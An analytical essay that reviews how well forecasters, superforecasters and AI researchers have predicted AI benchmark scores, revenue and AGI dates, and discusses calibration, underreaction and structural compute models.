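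Forecasts of benchmark scores then went badly wrong. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best score was then about 7 percent. The forecasters expected it to reach 13 percent, and it reached 50. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was 67.5. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Progress was slower than they had predicted only on a test of robustness. Steinhardt added that his own expectations had been even further off.

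The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts in the subjects of the questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
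|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The true ratio is probably much smaller, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four.

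Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

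Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens an argument in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which took the scant evidence then available as a reason to prefer superforecasters to domain experts on long-range questions. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

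The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also combines AI questions with questions about climate and weapons, so it doesn't show how well a trend would have predicted the four AI results.

### A better year for the crowd

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. The 421 respondents were an unusual group, and most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Of the 73 percent who reported experience in AI, most had five years or less.

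| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

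The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, after the survey opened. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was more accurate than assuming the starting score would not change. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some did not extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

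Respondents did less well outside benchmarks. They were told that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, and the median respondent expected it to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. The $4.7 billion figure was already out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

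Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular risk from its own models. The persuasion question has no result because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. For the others, the median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians therefore have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

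Some respondents also gave 80 percent ranges. The share of these ranges that contained the true value went from 58 percent on revenue to 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The average across seven questions was 77 percent, close to the 80 percent target. But everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so the hundreds of ranges provide evidence from only seven events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was again too cautious at the end of 2025. Its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier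 models had together already solved three of them. A model able to solve 14 percent of such problems would score 33 percent or more by luck about 5 percent of the time. The chance of a lucky top score is somewhat higher than that, because many models take the test and only the best score counts.

Short-range accuracy does not yet show who is right about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about how much the benchmarks measure.

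### Two dates from the same researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected the latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them. The table combines these results with figures from Sarma and colleagues and from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reported the first survey. Each date is the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50 percent.

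| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for high-level machine intelligence in 2022.)

Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the gap needs an explanation. AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, not when employers would let them, so slow adoption should not explain it, although Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as including economic deployment. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations imagine obstacles that do not occur to them when they think about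 tasks.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question about the same milestone differently can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole change between 2022 and 2023. Respondents probably work out a date when asked rather than having a fixed one in mind. The effect of wording makes any single date unreliable, but it doesn't explain the changes over time, because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

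A change in who answers could explain some of the movement. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. The 2024 round had a response rate of 10 percent, with 1,580 people remaining after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, so the 2042 forecast does not show what researchers thought in September 2026.

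Successive AI Impacts surveys put high-level machine intelligence 45, 37, 24 and then 18 years away, measured from the year of each survey. These figures do not fit the common complaint that AI predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever anyone asks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of an older survey, repeats that complaint.

### Other groups, other definitions

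The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates, although it answered more recently, in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

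The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming it would, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80 percent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the 50 percent point in the late 2050s. Because the question is about the panel's opinion, a forecaster who expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI should give a date later than the one they expect for AGI itself.

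When AGI is defined more loosely, some researchers say it already exists. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 percent said AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years, but 52 percent said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but groups surveyed in the same year differed by more than two decades, which is too large a gap to come only from different views about progress.

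Metaculus defines its AI milestones by lists of tests. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass a conversation test and an exam and learn to play a video game, among other things, while its "first general AI system" also needs robotic skills. In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. The date for weakly general AI had moved later since August 2025, while survey dates had generally moved earlier.

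### Why a revision is not a score

A median date can move later even when the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. If someone gives weakly general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, their median is always about 2.4 years away. In August 2025 it would be around January 2028, and by July 2026, if the AI still hadn't arrived, around December 2028. The date would have moved by 11 months with no change in the person's beliefs about the pace of AI. The later Metaculus date may reflect disappointment with recent models, or only the passing of time.

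The move from 2047 to 2042 in the AI Impacts surveys also doesn't measure accuracy. If AGI arrives in 2060, the revision made the forecast worse.

Some outcomes will also provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. Because both groups expected a "no", their Brier scores will be almost tied if he does not, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which would favour the experts but still be poor for both.

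### Too much reaction or too little?

Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that people underreact to news, whereas people who overreact tend to reverse their revisions later. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by two years, then 12, then five. The 12-year shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and researchers did not reverse any of it a year later. This looks more like underreaction than overreaction, although three revisions are few, and more good news about AI arrived in the meantime.

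Forecasts of FrontierMath scores are the best single example of overreaction. When o3 raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25, the median forecast went from about 30 percent below the eventual result to about 10 percent above it. Forecasters moved about a third too far, but their error would have been three times as large if they had ignored o3. Some of the overshoot may not have been their fault, because the 25 percent came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI, which measured the final result, usually gets somewhat lower scores.

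The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest the opposite mistake. In April 2026 the longest task that any AI system could complete 80 percent of the time was one that takes a skilled person 1.5 hours. Panelists predicted the record for the end of the year:

| Source of the forecast | 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
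| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 207 days | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the old seven-month trend, which had already fallen well behind actual progress. The comparison is approximate because that trend describes horizons at 50 percent success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached those of the experts and superforecasters.

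The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. They gave a 50 percent chance that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. Experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

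Superforecasters seem to have learned from being wrong. In the 2022 tournament they gave lower probabilities to rapid AI progress than the experts did, but by 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. These changes are modest, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

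Forecasters predicting AI capabilities one to three years ahead have more often underreacted to recent progress than overreacted to it. This may not be true of forecasts of AGI dates, because a person can accept every new benchmark score and still doubt that AGI is any closer.

### Are the experts independent of the models?

Agreement between experts, trends and structural models would be strong evidence if the forecasts were independent, but experts may be relying on the trends. The 2017 report on the first AI Impacts survey noted that experts on politics had done worse than crude extrapolation, but suggested that AI researchers might be more reliable because they could use the regular trends in their own field. If they do, their forecasts partly repeat those trends. Many of the AI Digest's respondents said they were extrapolating past growth, and the survey form gave them starting values.

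The people involved also overlap. Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and describes the survey as tracking a worldview close to that scenario. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, ranked third among the respondents. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

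Averaging three methods with independent errors would give an error 42 percent smaller than that of a single method. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 7 percent. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. Researchers running the next survey could estimate part of it by showing a random half of the respondents a published model before asking them to forecast a date.

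### Experts as a source of parameters

Experts can also supply the numbers in a structural model instead of naming a date. In the simplest case, they estimate how much effective compute AGI requires, R, and the modeller uses measured values for the effective compute available now, E, and for its growth, g, in factors of ten per year. The wait is then

years until AGI = log₁₀(R/E) / g

Suppose E was 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2024, as Crox estimated, and grows 10.7-fold a year, so g is about 1.03. An expert who thinks AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP would predict it for late 2027, and one who thinks it requires 10³⁶ FLOP would predict it for 2033. If growth slows to 3.6-fold a year, their dates become 2030 and 2041.

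The advantage of splitting up the forecast is that parts of it can be proved wrong early. Cotra's date of around 2050 can't be scored yet, but five years of data were enough to show that her growth rate for algorithms was far too low. Splitting up the forecast also shows what people disagree about, since an expert who expects chips to run short and one who thinks AGI needs more computation might name the same year. But the range of dates depends on the equation being right, and experts who think AGI needs a new idea instead of more computation can't express that in R.

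The AI Futures Model takes this approach and bases its compute requirement on METR's time horizons. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group has since improved its model and evidence and become somewhat more confident, but its dates moved only slightly earlier. The model's results still depend heavily on the forecaster's judgements, as the different medians of Lifland and Kokotajlo show.

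AI systems may soon supply some of these estimates cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system now ranks above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, and that many probably do on questions about data series. These systems could forecast next year's spending on chips or growth in training runs, where results arrive soon enough to correct the forecasts. Neither they nor human experts have had any feedback on their estimates of how much computation AGI requires.
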